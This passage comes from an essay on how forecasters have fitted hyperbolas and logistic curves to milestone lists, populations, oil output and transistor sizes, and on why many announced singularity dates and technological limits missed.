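This is Korotayev's hyperbola, with a constant close to both of his. Its end date is the year someone compiled the list. Modis's method of sorting dates into ever longer intervals moves almost any collection of events towards this pattern.

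The end date falls somewhat later than the last milestone, because the last gap is never zero. When each gap is about half as long as the one before, the time from the last milestone to the end date roughly equals the last gap. The end date therefore depends on how finely the compiler divides recent history. Richard Coren's list of 13 transitions, which Modis used as a check, has no transition between printing in 1445 and digital computing in 1945. Coren counted these dates back from 2140, more than a century after Korotayev's end dates.

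Refitting Modis's list using only the milestones up to 1900 gives an end date of about 2030, give or take some fifty years. This favours Korotayev, since dropping the last two milestones hardly changes the date. But Modis chose the earlier milestones in about 2000. Someone compiling the list in 1900 would probably have included the railway and the telegraph, and the shorter gaps in the nineteenth century would have brought the end date much closer to 1900.

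### Whether the two lists are independent

The lists' agreement would be weak evidence if they had shared sources, but Korotayev compared the references and found no work that both Modis and Panov had used for their original lists. Modis relied on Western publications in English, and Panov mostly on Russian ones. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists.

This answers the objection about shared references, but both men may still have selected events in the same way. Modis published in 2002 and Panov presented his results in 2003. Their last gaps were 45 and 41 years. Two compilers who spread events evenly over a logarithmic scale, and ended their lists at about the same time with similar gaps, would get similar end dates even if they had no sources in common.

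Panov's list also gives different dates under different methods. Korotayev gets 2027 from it, while Bellina and colleagues get 2016. In *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, Korotayev (2017) gives 2004 for what he calls the "Panov–Diakonov singularity".

### A model of recombined inventions

Bellina and colleagues offer an explanation of why milestones might follow a hyperbola. In their model, new things arise from combinations of existing ones, as when an inventor assembles a tool from known parts. A system with M elements has about 2^M possible combinations. Larger ones are harder to realise, so the model multiplies the number of combinations of i elements by α^i, where α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up combinations of every size gives, approximately,

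dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M,

where ν sets the time scale. Each new milestone multiplies the rate by 1 + α. If ρ stands for the rate dM/dt, and β for the natural logarithm of 1 + α, then

dρ/dt = βρ².

The solution is again the hyperbola, with 1/β in place of Korotayev's 2.054. The fitted α is 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's.

The model makes the pattern easier to understand, but it is only weak evidence that the pattern is real, because the authors adapt it to each case. For population they use only pairs, so they think Korotayev was wrong to treat the population and milestone curves as products of one process.

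Converting a step-by-step model into a smooth one produces the end date. In the step-by-step model, M is finite in every year, as output was when Roodman gave his model time steps of realistic length. The smooth approximation suits milestones poorly because a single gap between milestones takes up about half the time left before the end date.

The smooth version puts the end date for Modis's list at 2058, give or take 18 years. Bellina and colleagues also calculated the next milestones one at a time to show that milestones could continue past this date. They got 2045 and then 2065, which is after the supposed singularity.

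Their example does not quite prove the point, because each gap is about a third shorter than the last. Gaps of 45, 30, 20 and 13 years, continued at that rate, add up to a finite total, so the milestones converge around 2103. The end date disappears only if the steps have a fixed length, such as a year.

All these end dates for Modis's list are also probably twenty years too late, because Bellina and colleagues count his milestones back from 2020, whereas he counted from 2000. As a result, they place the transistor and the structure of DNA around 1970. Correcting this moves the 2058 end date to 2038. Panov's list has the right dates, but the end date they calculate from it, 2016, was already nine years in the past when they published it.

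They consider it almost impossible to estimate the end date reliably. They also reject Korotayev's view that the date signals a coming slowdown, because the equations contain no limits on growth and so cannot be used to predict when one will take effect. They found that American patents, which are a continuous count of inventions rather than a selection of memorable ones, have grown exponentially since 1900, which implies no end date.

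## Forecasting a ceiling with S-shaped curves

A logistic curve, unlike a hyperbola, levels off at a limit. Forecasters have used it since the 1840s to calculate how far growth will go and when it will start to slow. In most of the well-known cases, growth has passed the ceiling they calculated.

### Three numbers from one curve

Written as a function of time, the logistic curve is

N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t_m))).

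A fit to data yields three numbers. K is the ceiling. The steepness, r, is the quantity's growth rate while it is still far below K. The midpoint, t_m, is the year of the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half of K. If r is 5 per cent a year, the quantity takes about 88 years to grow from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths.

The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is r(1 − N/K), where N is the current size and K is the ceiling. Plotted against size, this rate is a straight line that starts at r and falls to zero at K. Early data all lie near the start of that line. Suppose growth began at 5 per cent a year and is measured at 4.5 per cent when the quantity reaches 10. Extending the line gives a ceiling of 100. If the true rate is 4.75 per cent, the ceiling is 200, and if it is still 5 per cent, there is no ceiling. Once the quantity has reached 50 and growth has halved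 to 2.5 per cent, the same error of 0.25 percentage points moves the ceiling only from 100 to 111.

The table shows two logistic curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of four. The first has a steepness of 5 per cent and a midpoint in year 100. The second has a steepness of 4.85 per cent and a midpoint 31.5 years later.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
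| 20 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 40 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| 60 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| 80 | 26.9 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 71.3 |
| 150 | 92.4 | 284 |
| 200 | 99.3 | 386 |

The two curves stay within 2 per cent of each other for sixty years. A forecaster with good data could not begin to choose between them until year 80, when the gap is 13 per cent.

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis, the physicist behind one of the milestone lists, measured this uncertainty in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They fitted some 35,000 curves to simulated data, varying the size of the errors and how much of the curve the data covered. In one of their results, which Modis gives in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), if the data cover about half of the curve and each point is accurate to about 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

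The result holds only for logistic growth. It also requires a forecaster to know that the data cover half of the curve, and the halfway point depends on the ceiling. Someone who fits too low a ceiling will think growth is further along than it is and so be too confident.

Fitted S-curves often set the ceiling too low. Modis warns that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as the data permit. To compensate, he repeats each fit with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later. He blames bad luck, since the error was within his 20 per cent margin at 95 per cent confidence. One such miss proves little, but an error that large should happen less than one time in ten.

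### A slowdown without a peak

An epidemic tests such forecasts quickly because it can pass through the whole curve in months. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) studies the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. In its model, people who could catch the virus enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another, to do essential work or in breach of the rules.

In this model, infections grow exponentially at first, growth slows as people go into confinement, and infections then follow a new exponential. If few enough people leave confinement, the new exponential is a decline, so infections have peaked. Otherwise it is slower growth, which continues until the virus runs out of people to infect. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend is not evidence that a peak is coming. With the middle values of the Spanish fit, the doubling time of cases rises from 1.7 days to 31 days, and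 confinement alone never produces a peak.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to the daily figures from 1 to 29 March 2020. It matched those figures well, but only 26 per cent of the versions compatible with them led to a peak. The actual peak came around 18 April, after the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March. The forecast assumed that the earlier measures would continue, so this peak does not make it wrong. But Castro and colleagues could not have learned of the closure from the March figures, because the government had not yet decided on it.

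Even after the peak, with data up to 9 May, the forecast date for confirmed cases to fall below 1,000 still varied by about three months. Castro and colleagues then removed measurement error by generating artificial data from the model itself. They chose constants for which confinement fails to stop the epidemic and fitted only the growing phase. The curves compatible with these data still varied widely, and 3 per cent of them had a peak. Adding more data points did not always narrow the spread.

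Critics object to using logistic curves for epidemics because such a curve has a ceiling by assumption, so it cannot represent growth that slows down and then continues. Anyone who fits one will read every slowdown as the approach to a limit. The same problem affects forecasts of population and technology, which grow much more slowly than an epidemic, so a poor forecast can look accurate for decades.

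### Verhulst's limit for Belgium

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838. In 1845 he used it to calculate the largest population his country could reach. He got a limit of 6.6 million from populations of 3.627 million in 1815, 4.247 million in 1830 and 4.801 million in 1845.

Three figures are just enough to determine three constants, so none are left to check the curve against. The limit is also extremely sensitive to the last figure. Raising the 1845 population by 1 per cent gives a limit of 7.8 million, and raising it by 2 per cent gives 10.5 million. Raising it by 4 per cent removes the limit, because growth is then no longer slowing.

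Verhulst tried again in 1847 with a different assumption about how crowding slows growth, and got a limit of 9.4 million. Belgium's population passed his first limit around 1900 and his second in the 1960s, and is now nearly 12 million.

### Pearl and Reed's limit for the United States

In *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States* (1920), the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed, both at Johns Hopkins University, fitted the same curve to the thirteen American censuses from 1790 to 1910. They got a ceiling of 197.27 million people and a midpoint in 1914. According to *The shadow of the world's future*, they and others took the name "logistic curve" from Verhulst.

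*The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compared the forecast with the next three censuses and fitted a second curve to data that included them. The table extends the comparison with counts from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*. All figures are in millions.

| Year | 1920 curve | 1940 curve | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | fitted | 105.7 |
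| 1930 | 122.4 | fitted | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | fitted | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The 1930 forecast, made from data that ended twenty years earlier, was only 0.3 per cent too low. The 1940 forecast was 3.7 per cent too high, after a decade of economic depression in which Americans had fewer children. Pearl and colleagues did not know whether the slowdown was temporary or a new trend. Their second curve treated it as part of the trend and lowered the ceiling to 184 million, which made the forecast worse. Births rose sharply after the Second World War, immigration later increased, and the population passed the original ceiling in 1967. The 2020 census counted 331 million people.

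By Debecker and Modis's later standard, the 1920 ceiling should have been fairly reliable. The data covered nearly half of the fitted curve, and census errors were far below 10 per cent. A margin of 20 per cent would have allowed for up to 237 million people, but the population was already 250 million in 1990. The census counts were accurate enough, but the US population did not keep following a single logistic curve.

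Pearl and Reed expected a population to stay on its curve only if there was "no serious or cataclysmic alteration" of the climatic, biological, economic or social conditions, and they promised a new curve if conditions changed. This qualification is reasonable, but it makes the ceiling much less useful, since nobody in 1920 could know how long the conditions would last. A logistic curve that Texas A&M fitted to all the censuses up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million, more than twice the original ceiling.

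### Price and the growth of science

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price applied the same reasoning to science. The numbers of scientists and journals had doubled every ten to fifteen years for about three centuries. Another century of this growth would have required more scientists than people. Price concluded that science was growing along a logistic curve, and thought it had probably passed the midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s.

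A quantity that follows a logistic curve can at most double after the curve's midpoint. The number of papers published each year has grown by roughly 4 or 5 per cent a year since Price wrote, and is now more than ten times as large. As a forecast of output, his midpoint was therefore too early by several doublings.

Price was more accurate about money. He argued that research could not keep taking a larger share of the economy, and American spending on research and development has stayed between about 2 and 4 per cent of national output since the early 1960s. But a limit on the share was little help in predicting when total research would stop growing. The economy grew, other countries built up their own research, and a steady share of a growing world economy could pay for many more scientists.

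### Hubbert's peak

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), M. King Hubbert, a geologist at the oil company Shell, started with the ceiling, the total amount of oil that producers could ever extract, rather than trying to find it from the curve. Yearly production starts at zero and must return to zero when the oil runs out, so the area under its graph equals the total. If production follows a symmetrical bell shape, the running total follows a logistic curve, and production peaks when half the oil has been extracted.

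Hubbert started from geologists' estimates, adjusted some of them upward, and arrived at a total of 150 billion barrels for the United States. Producers had already extracted about 52.5 billion, and output was still rising. He found that almost any plausible production curve with that total as the area under it had to peak at about 1965. He then added 50 billion barrels, eight times as much as the huge East Texas field held, and the peak moved only to about 1970. The larger total delayed the peak so little because production was already high. At 3 billion barrels a year, 50 billion is less than 17 years' supply, and much of it would be produced during the long decline after the peak.

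American output peaked in November 1970 at 10 million barrels a day, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. Output for the year was 3.5 billion barrels, about a sixth more than the 3 billion Hubbert had forecast. His forecast was the best in this group, though the successful date came from the higher of his two totals, and the lower one put the peak five years too early.

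Other experts had expected far more oil. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* describes Hubbert's long dispute with Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* includes a rival estimate from 1962, implied by McKelvey's reasoning, of 885 to 1,000 billion barrels. A forecaster who started from that total would have put the peak much later than 1970.

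After 1970, output declined for most of four decades, to about 5 million barrels a day in 2008. It then rose steeply as companies extracted oil from shale by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock open with high-pressure fluid. Annual output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. The total extracted since the nineteenth century passed 200 billion barrels around 2010. Hubbert had said that his reserve figures covered only oil that existing techniques could extract. He expected better techniques to make the decline gentler, but did not foresee a second, higher peak.

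Hubbert's other forecasts show how much depended on the estimate of the total recoverable amount. For world oil, he assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and forecast a peak in about 2000, but output is higher now than it was then. When he wrote, the estimate for the Middle East had already risen from 155 billion barrels to 375 billion within a few years. For American coal, he forecast a peak in about 2150. Production has been falling since 2008, mainly because power stations switched to cheap gas, and most of the coal is still in the ground.

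### Huebner's limit to innovation

The physicist Jonathan Huebner used similar curves to argue that technology as a whole was approaching a limit. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005), he took 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a published history of science and technology. He divided each year's count by the world's population and fitted a bell-shaped curve, modified to allow for population growth.

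Huebner's curve peaks in 1873 at about 16 events a year per billion people. In 2024 it falls below three, the highest rate reached during the Dark Ages. He added up the events under the curve to get an economic limit to technology, of which humanity had supposedly reached 85 per cent in 2004. The total reaches 90 per cent of the limit in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. As a second measure, he used the number of US patents granted to American residents divided by the country's population, which peaked in 1916.

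The comparison with the Dark Ages is less dramatic than it sounds because it uses a per-person rate. Multiplying that rate by population gives about 23 events for 2024, slightly more than the same curve gives for 1873. Huebner wrote that he did not mean to predict precisely when innovation would reach a given level, and he told Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, that he was "certainly not predicting that the dark ages will reoccur in 2024".

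Adler also collected objections. Kurzweil called the list of events arbitrary, although one could say the same of the milestones in his own book. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler preferred to measure capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, some of which had grown exponentially. John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, argued that innovation was moving inside machines. Designing a modern car, for example, takes an enormous amount of computation, but nobody lists each step as an invention.

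Huebner replied to Smart that it made no difference whether humans or machines did the innovating, and that an event was probably minor if the people who chronicle technology did not notice it. This answer is consistent, but it means that his curve measures what historians find memorable. In the paper he argued that subjective lists are useful if the compilers apply the same criteria throughout. That is hard to do for recent decades because the consequences of recent events are still unclear. Historians also have limited space. If they list a steady number of events for each decade while population grows, the rate per person falls even if innovation does not slow.

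Dividing by world population raises another problem. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argues that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of humanity. Population growth in countries with little research then lowers the number of innovations per person, even if no one becomes less inventive. Huebner had anticipated this objection and offered the patent figures partly as an answer, since they cover a single rich country.

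But the patent figures no longer support him. His own chart showed an upswing in the 1990s. Smart checked newer data and found that patents per person were back to 95 per cent of their peak, according to a passage from his review in the forum thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). By the mid-2010s, Americans were receiving more than 400 patents a year per million people, above the old peak. Changes in patent law and corporate strategy explain some of the rise, so it does not prove that Americans have become more inventive. Because such changes can affect patent counts, the earlier fall was also poor evidence of a limit.

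Huebner's event counts correlate at 0.865 with figures that the writer Charles Murray compiled for a different purpose, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* This makes the pattern less likely to be a quirk of one book, though both compilers could share the same blind spots. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A global decline in research productivity?*, found that research in China and Germany was yielding less for the same effort, as other economists had found for the United States. Huebner may therefore have been right that each advance now takes more work, but his ceiling does not follow from that, because more researchers can make up for lower productivity.

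No one can check the forecast for 2024 on his original terms, because the list of events ends in 2003 and any extension would depend on its compiler's judgement.

### When a second curve begins

Hubbert did better than the others largely because drilling and geological surveys gave him an estimate of the ceiling that was independent of the growth curve. In 1956, American producers had extracted only about a quarter of his larger total, so a logistic fit alone would have left the ceiling very uncertain. He was also forecasting only 14 years ahead. Pearl and Reed had no independent evidence, and their good result for 1930 shows only that a population near the middle of a smooth curve is easy to extrapolate for twenty years. Independent evidence has to be accurate to help, and in the world oil forecast it was not.

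Even a correct ceiling applies only to a particular resource and a particular way of using it. Hubbert's paper gives the example of oil output in Illinois. Prospectors there first relied on the few places where rock showed through the glacial soil. Within about five years they had found most of the oil they could find that way, and they found no new fields for 25 years. In 1937 companies began to use the seismograph, which maps buried rock with shock waves, and in 1940 output reached a second peak considerably higher than the first. Shale drilling later brought US oil output as a whole to a second, higher peak.

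Modis considers such sequences normal. He argues that S-curves come in cascades, as a new product or technology takes over from one that has filled its niche, and that a large S-curve can consist of several smaller ones. He calculates that the transition is smoothest when the new curve has reached 3 per cent of its ceiling as the old one reaches 90 per cent.

The idea describes much of technological history well, but it makes forecasting harder because someone has to decide what belongs to the current curve. Modis illustrated this in 2007 with Microsoft. A logistic curve fitted to its quarterly revenue levels off, while one fitted to its cumulative revenue implies that quarterly revenue will peak and then fall. He favoured the second and thought the company's niche might already be half full, unless Microsoft changed so much that it became a different species. Its yearly revenue has since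 grown from $51 billion to about $282 billion in 2025, more than tripling after inflation. Modis could say that cloud computing made Microsoft a different species, but the ceiling was no use as a forecast if such a change can be identified only after sales have passed it.

A second curve is easier to anticipate when the next resource or technique is already in limited use. Huebner named several inventions that might reverse the decline he described, including artificial intelligence and tools for filtering information, but his curve contained no estimate of when they would arrive or how much they would add. Similarly, a forecaster could not have predicted the arrival of the seismograph from Illinois's 25 years of declining oil production.

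## Technological limits announced in advance

Transport speeds have followed a series of S-curves. Horses, trains and aeroplanes each got faster for a while and then levelled off, and each time a new kind of vehicle took over. A forecaster who plots only the fastest vehicle of each period gets a single rising line, an "envelope curve" that touches the tops of the smaller curves. The physicist Robert Ayres recommended such curves in *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969). They appeal to forecasters because they can be extended without knowing what the next vehicle will be, but the extrapolated line keeps rising even if there is no next vehicle.

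Technology forecasters have also made the opposite mistake and announced limits that engineers soon passed. Transistors are the best-known case.

### The speed curve

In 1953, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speed of vehicles over time and extended the curve. It predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity, about 17,500 mph, late in 1957 and escape velocity, about 25,000 mph, shortly afterwards. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described the chart in a 1961 article, part of which appeared as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. Stine's own data began with a person running at 10 mph in 30,000 BC and a horse at 30 mph in about 2000 BC. Trains went from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905, and aeroplanes from 30 mph in 1903 to twice the speed of sound, about 1,300 mph, in 1952.

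Experts who relied on judgement expected spaceflight to advance much more slowly than it did. Shortly after Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, I. M. Levitt, the director of the Fels Planetarium, expected a trip to the Moon in about 2000. *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions early in 1958 and put the first person in orbit between 1970 and 1980. A Soviet probe reached escape velocity in January 1959, Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

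Stine wrote about the 1953 forecast after it had come true, so it may have been less exact than he remembered. Governments were also developing ballistic missiles in 1953, so the vehicle that would continue the curve was foreseeable.

Stine then extended the curve much further. It still bent upwards on semi-logarithmic paper, where exponential growth is a straight line, and even when he also put time on a logarithmic scale running backwards. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and worried that this forecast might be too cautious.

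Stine's speed curve was steepest at its end. Speed rose about thirteenfold between the Mach 2 aeroplane of 1952 and Sputnik in 1957. If it had kept rising thirteenfold every five years, it would have passed the speed of light, 671 million mph, in about 1978. Stine's date therefore depended heavily on the single change from aeroplane to satellite.

The crew of Apollo 10 set the human speed record in 1969, when they reached 24,790 mph on their way back from the Moon. The record still stood in 1982 and in 2006, when Foresight for Development's *2050 and the Future of Transportation* cited it, and no one has travelled faster since. Space probes have gone faster, mainly by falling towards the Sun. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph in 2024, less than 0.1% of the speed of light.

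The physics of rockets makes this plateau unsurprising. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket gains a speed of

v = u ln(M/m),

where u is the speed of its exhaust, M its mass with fuel and m its mass once the fuel is gone. Chemical fuels give an exhaust speed of at most about 4.5 kilometres a second. To gain 11 kilometres a second, roughly escape velocity, a rocket has to start about 12 times as heavy as it ends. For twice that speed the ratio is about 130, and for four times it is about 18,000. Each doubling of speed squares the ratio, so doublings become harder and harder, whereas Stine's curve required them to come faster and faster. Engineers had known the equation for half a century when he wrote.

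In *The Spike* (1997), the writer Damien Broderick objects that Stine's curves merely joined four or five unrelated histories. He also calculates that pushing a 100-ton ship to 99.99 per cent of the speed of light would take the energy of more than 220 million megatons of explosive. The standard formula gives about 150 million, which is still roughly a thousand years of humanity's present energy use. Stine answered the energy problem with another curve, expecting that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces.

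Stine insisted that forecasters should consider all trends together, and found that all of them went to infinity before 2000. He forecast that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. The agreement among the trends gave him false confidence, because he had extended every curve in the same way. When Broderick (1996) asked him about the article, Stine stood by it and replied that science fiction was "STILL too conservative".

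Others have since drawn the speed chart with the plateau included. On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly discusses a version by George Whitesides, then head of the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic. Whitesides noted that people could reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases resumed, a condition Kelly called a "big if".

### Limits on the size of transistors

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue until 1975. The prediction held, and he then lowered the predicted rate to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965: "Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*. The museum calls the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy because the industry adopted it as a target.

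Most of the increase came from smaller transistors. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls the current between two others, the source and the drain. A thin layer of insulation separates the gate from the channel through which the current flows. Scientists and engineers repeatedly calculated how small a transistor could be. The table gives sizes in microns, or thousandths of a millimetre. The last column gives approximate dates of commercial production.

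| Announced | Smallest size | Assumption | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962, Wallmark and Marcus | About 10 microns | Heat, cosmic rays and random variation in impurities make smaller devices unreliable | Early 1970s |
| Moore, by his own recollection | 1 micron | Chipmakers cannot print details finer than the wavelength of visible light | Late 1980s |
| 1972, Hoeneisen and Mead | 0.15 microns | Conventional design, with lower voltages | 2000 |
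| 1977, lithography experts | 1.4 microns | Lenses and factory methods stay much as they are | Mid-1980s |
| 1998, Intel engineers | 0.1 microns (gate length) | Insulation stays silicon dioxide, which leaks if it is too thin | 2001 |
| 2001, James Meindl | 0.01 microns (channel length) | Transistors with two gates | Not yet |

Some of these estimates were more pessimistic than others, and calculating a limit could encourage the industry as well as discourage it. *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics* (Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972) worked out how small a transistor could be before its insulation broke down or current leaked straight from source to drain. In the interview *Q&A*, Carver Mead says their limit of 150 nanometres was about a hundred times smaller than anyone had thought possible, and that people then began to take seriously how far away the limit was.

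The obstacles were mostly real. Robert Keyes of IBM showed in 1975 that transistors would behave less alike as they shrank, because each would contain only a small, random number of impurity atoms. Engineers ran into this problem, and later designs reduced it by using channels with very few impurities. Leakage through silicon dioxide was also a real obstacle. By 2003, Intel had thinned the layer to 1.2 nanometres, about half the 2.3-nanometre minimum its engineers had given five years earlier, but it could go little further and switched to a different insulator in 2007.

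The semiconductor industry's official roadmaps contained both targets and warnings of limits. Their tables marked in red any future requirement that nobody knew how to meet, and engineers called a column of these cells the "red brick wall". Meindl, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, said in a report carried by SpaceNews that the wall had become serious even for requirements only five years away, but that the industry had always depended on inventions nobody could predict. The last of these roadmaps, published in 2016, forecast that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021 because stacking them would be more economical.

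Extending the trend often worked better than calculating a limit. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988), from Bell Labs, noted that the smallest features on commercial chips had shrunk by about 13 per cent a year since 1958. At that rate they would reach 0.5 microns in the early 1990s and 0.1 microns around 2000. The first forecast was right and the second was only about three years early. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law*, the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson puts his record on Moore's law at "38:0". The tally is his own, but few predictions of the law's end had been borne out by then.

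### Why experts misjudged optical lithography

The limit experts announced most often concerned chip printing. In optical lithography, a machine called an aligner shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer covered with a light-sensitive chemical. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994; published in *Research Policy* in 1995), Rebecca Henderson, then at MIT, investigated why the technology outlived so many predictions of its end. She interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and compiled the costs and sales of every aligner development project from 1962 to 1986.

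Two formulas underlay the predictions. The smallest detail an aligner can print, its resolution, is

R = k₁λ/NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture, which is larger for wider lenses, and k₁ depends on the resist and the manufacturing process. The depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp, is

D = k₂λ/NA².

Around 1977, experts took k₁ as 1 and k₂ as 0.5, which made the ratio of depth of focus to resolution (D/R) equal to 0.5/NA, where NA is the numerical aperture. Chip factories wanted a depth of focus at least three times the resolution, because wafers are not perfectly flat and machines do not focus perfectly. That limited the numerical aperture to about 0.167, which was also roughly the maximum for the mirror-based aligners of the time. Only a shorter wavelength could then improve resolution, and experts doubted that they could take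 it below about 0.24 microns.

The formulas were correct. The next table shows what happened to the limit as engineers abandoned the assumptions one after another.

| Assumptions | Smallest detail |
|---|---|
| Wavelength 0.436 microns, NA 0.167, k₁ = 1 | 2.6 microns |
| Shortest practical wavelength, 0.24 microns | 1.44 microns |
| NA raised to 0.5 | 0.48 microns |
| k₁ reduced to 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

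The larger lenses came from outside the established industry. Aligners that used glass lenses instead of mirrors appeared in 1978, and the Japanese optical companies Nikon and Canon then improved lens design in ways that took Western rivals years to match. The larger lenses were useful only because chip factories learned to control their processes so well that a depth of focus equal to the resolution became enough. Better resists and masks brought k₁ down to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in laboratories.

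Henderson argues that experts had stopped noticing these assumptions. After years of improving one design in small steps, they took the performance of its lenses, resists and customers for granted. They treated current values as constants, put them into a physical formula and got what looked like a law of nature. She adds that if X-rays had replaced light on schedule, historians would have concluded that the formula had predicted it.

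Belief in a limit also affects investment. IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. Companies also spent heavily on electron beams, which had drawn lines less than 100 nanometres wide as early as 1960, according to Fabian Pease, an engineer who reviewed the attempts to replace light. But an electron beam draws a pattern one point at a time, so more transistors mean more time per wafer. Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history* reports that supporters hoped for 30 wafers an hour when three was a good result. It describes the "classic error" of the period as seeing lithography as a tool instead of a system with many parts.

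The predicted date for replacing optical lithography kept moving later, much as fitted critical times do. In 1979, *Electronics* magazine expected electron beams to take over by 1985. In 1985, it expected optical machines to outsell X-ray ones until 1994. *The Potential Of Optical Lithography* (Nakase, 1985) correctly predicted that industry would achieve half-micron details with light rather than electron beams, but its forecast that this would happen before 1990 was a few years early.

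Henderson reported that experts in 1994 put the limit at about 0.2 microns, which wrongly implied that optical lithography would be replaced within three or four years. Around the end of the decade, Hardin described how researchers in Texas had printed 0.08-micron details with a laser that experts had expected to struggle at 0.1 microns. Chipmakers later raised the numerical aperture to 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and they also brought k₁ below 0.3. At a wavelength of 193 nanometres, these values give details of about 40 nanometres. Chipmakers printed still finer patterns by exposing each layer several times. Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, did not enter mass production until 2019. Its wavelength is close to that of the X-rays that were supposed to replace optical lithography forty years earlier.

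Henderson studied only optical lithography, which she chose because it had passed its predicted limits. She also cites the historian Edward Constant's account of aircraft engineers who foresaw the limits of the piston engine from basic physics and turned to jets. No one has counted how many announced limits held, and the failed predictions may be retold more often because they make better stories.

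### What did end

Some trends in computing ended while transistors were still shrinking. Until the early 2000s, each new generation of chips reduced every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by about 30 per cent. Each transistor took up half as much area, switched 40 per cent faster and used about half as much power. A chip could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run faster without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM.

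The voltage could not keep falling because a transistor with a lower switching voltage leaks more current when it is off. At room temperature, every reduction of roughly 60 to 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. Once voltages stopped falling, shrinking transistors while speeding them up as before would have doubled the heat per square millimetre with every generation, so chipmakers gave up most of the extra speed. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 0.1 gigahertz in 1994, 3.8 in 2004 and about 6 in 2024.

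Intel had talked publicly of chips running at 10 gigahertz. The industry had often announced the end of another trend too early, but it expected clock speeds to rise further than they did. The software engineer Dan Luu recalls that chip engineers around 2000 widely expected Dennard scaling to end, and that undergraduate classes discussed it, but people could not have foreseen this from the curve of rising speeds alone.

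Semiconductor Digest's *…twice the number of components won’t appear on the next IC chip* argues that buyers of a new chip generation used to get more, faster and cheaper transistors together, but now have to choose one of the three. Transistor costs clearly stopped falling at the old rate after about 2012, but industry figures disagree about whether they have stopped falling altogether or are falling much more slowly.

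Growth in transistor density has slowed too. Nvidia's largest data-centre chips are useful for comparison because each is a little over 800 square millimetres, close to the largest a lithography machine can print. They had 21 billion transistors in 2017, 54 billion in 2020 and 80 billion in 2022. In 2024 Nvidia joined two such chips, with 104 billion each, into one product. The doubling time lengthened from 2.2 years to 3.6 and then to more than five, although the 2024 chips used only a variant of the previous manufacturing process. TSMC, which makes these chips, began mass production with its "2-nanometre" process late in 2025 and claims about 15 per cent more density than with the process before it. The name does not describe any part of the transistor, whose gates are still longer than the 10 nanometres in Meindl's forecast.

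Whether Moore's law has ended therefore depends on whether one counts transistors per product or per square millimetre. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that every two years gives about 220 billion by 2024, close to the 208 billion in Nvidia's double chip, so the count per product was still on schedule. The count per square millimetre, which is closer to what the announced limits were about, had fallen well behind.

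### How forecast errors grow with time

Judging how reliable trends are in general requires more than famous successes and failures. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend forecasts on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals, beer and milk. They repeatedly picked a past year, extended the cost trend from the few years before it, and compared the forecast with the actual cost. Using five yearly cost changes for each forecast, they could make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

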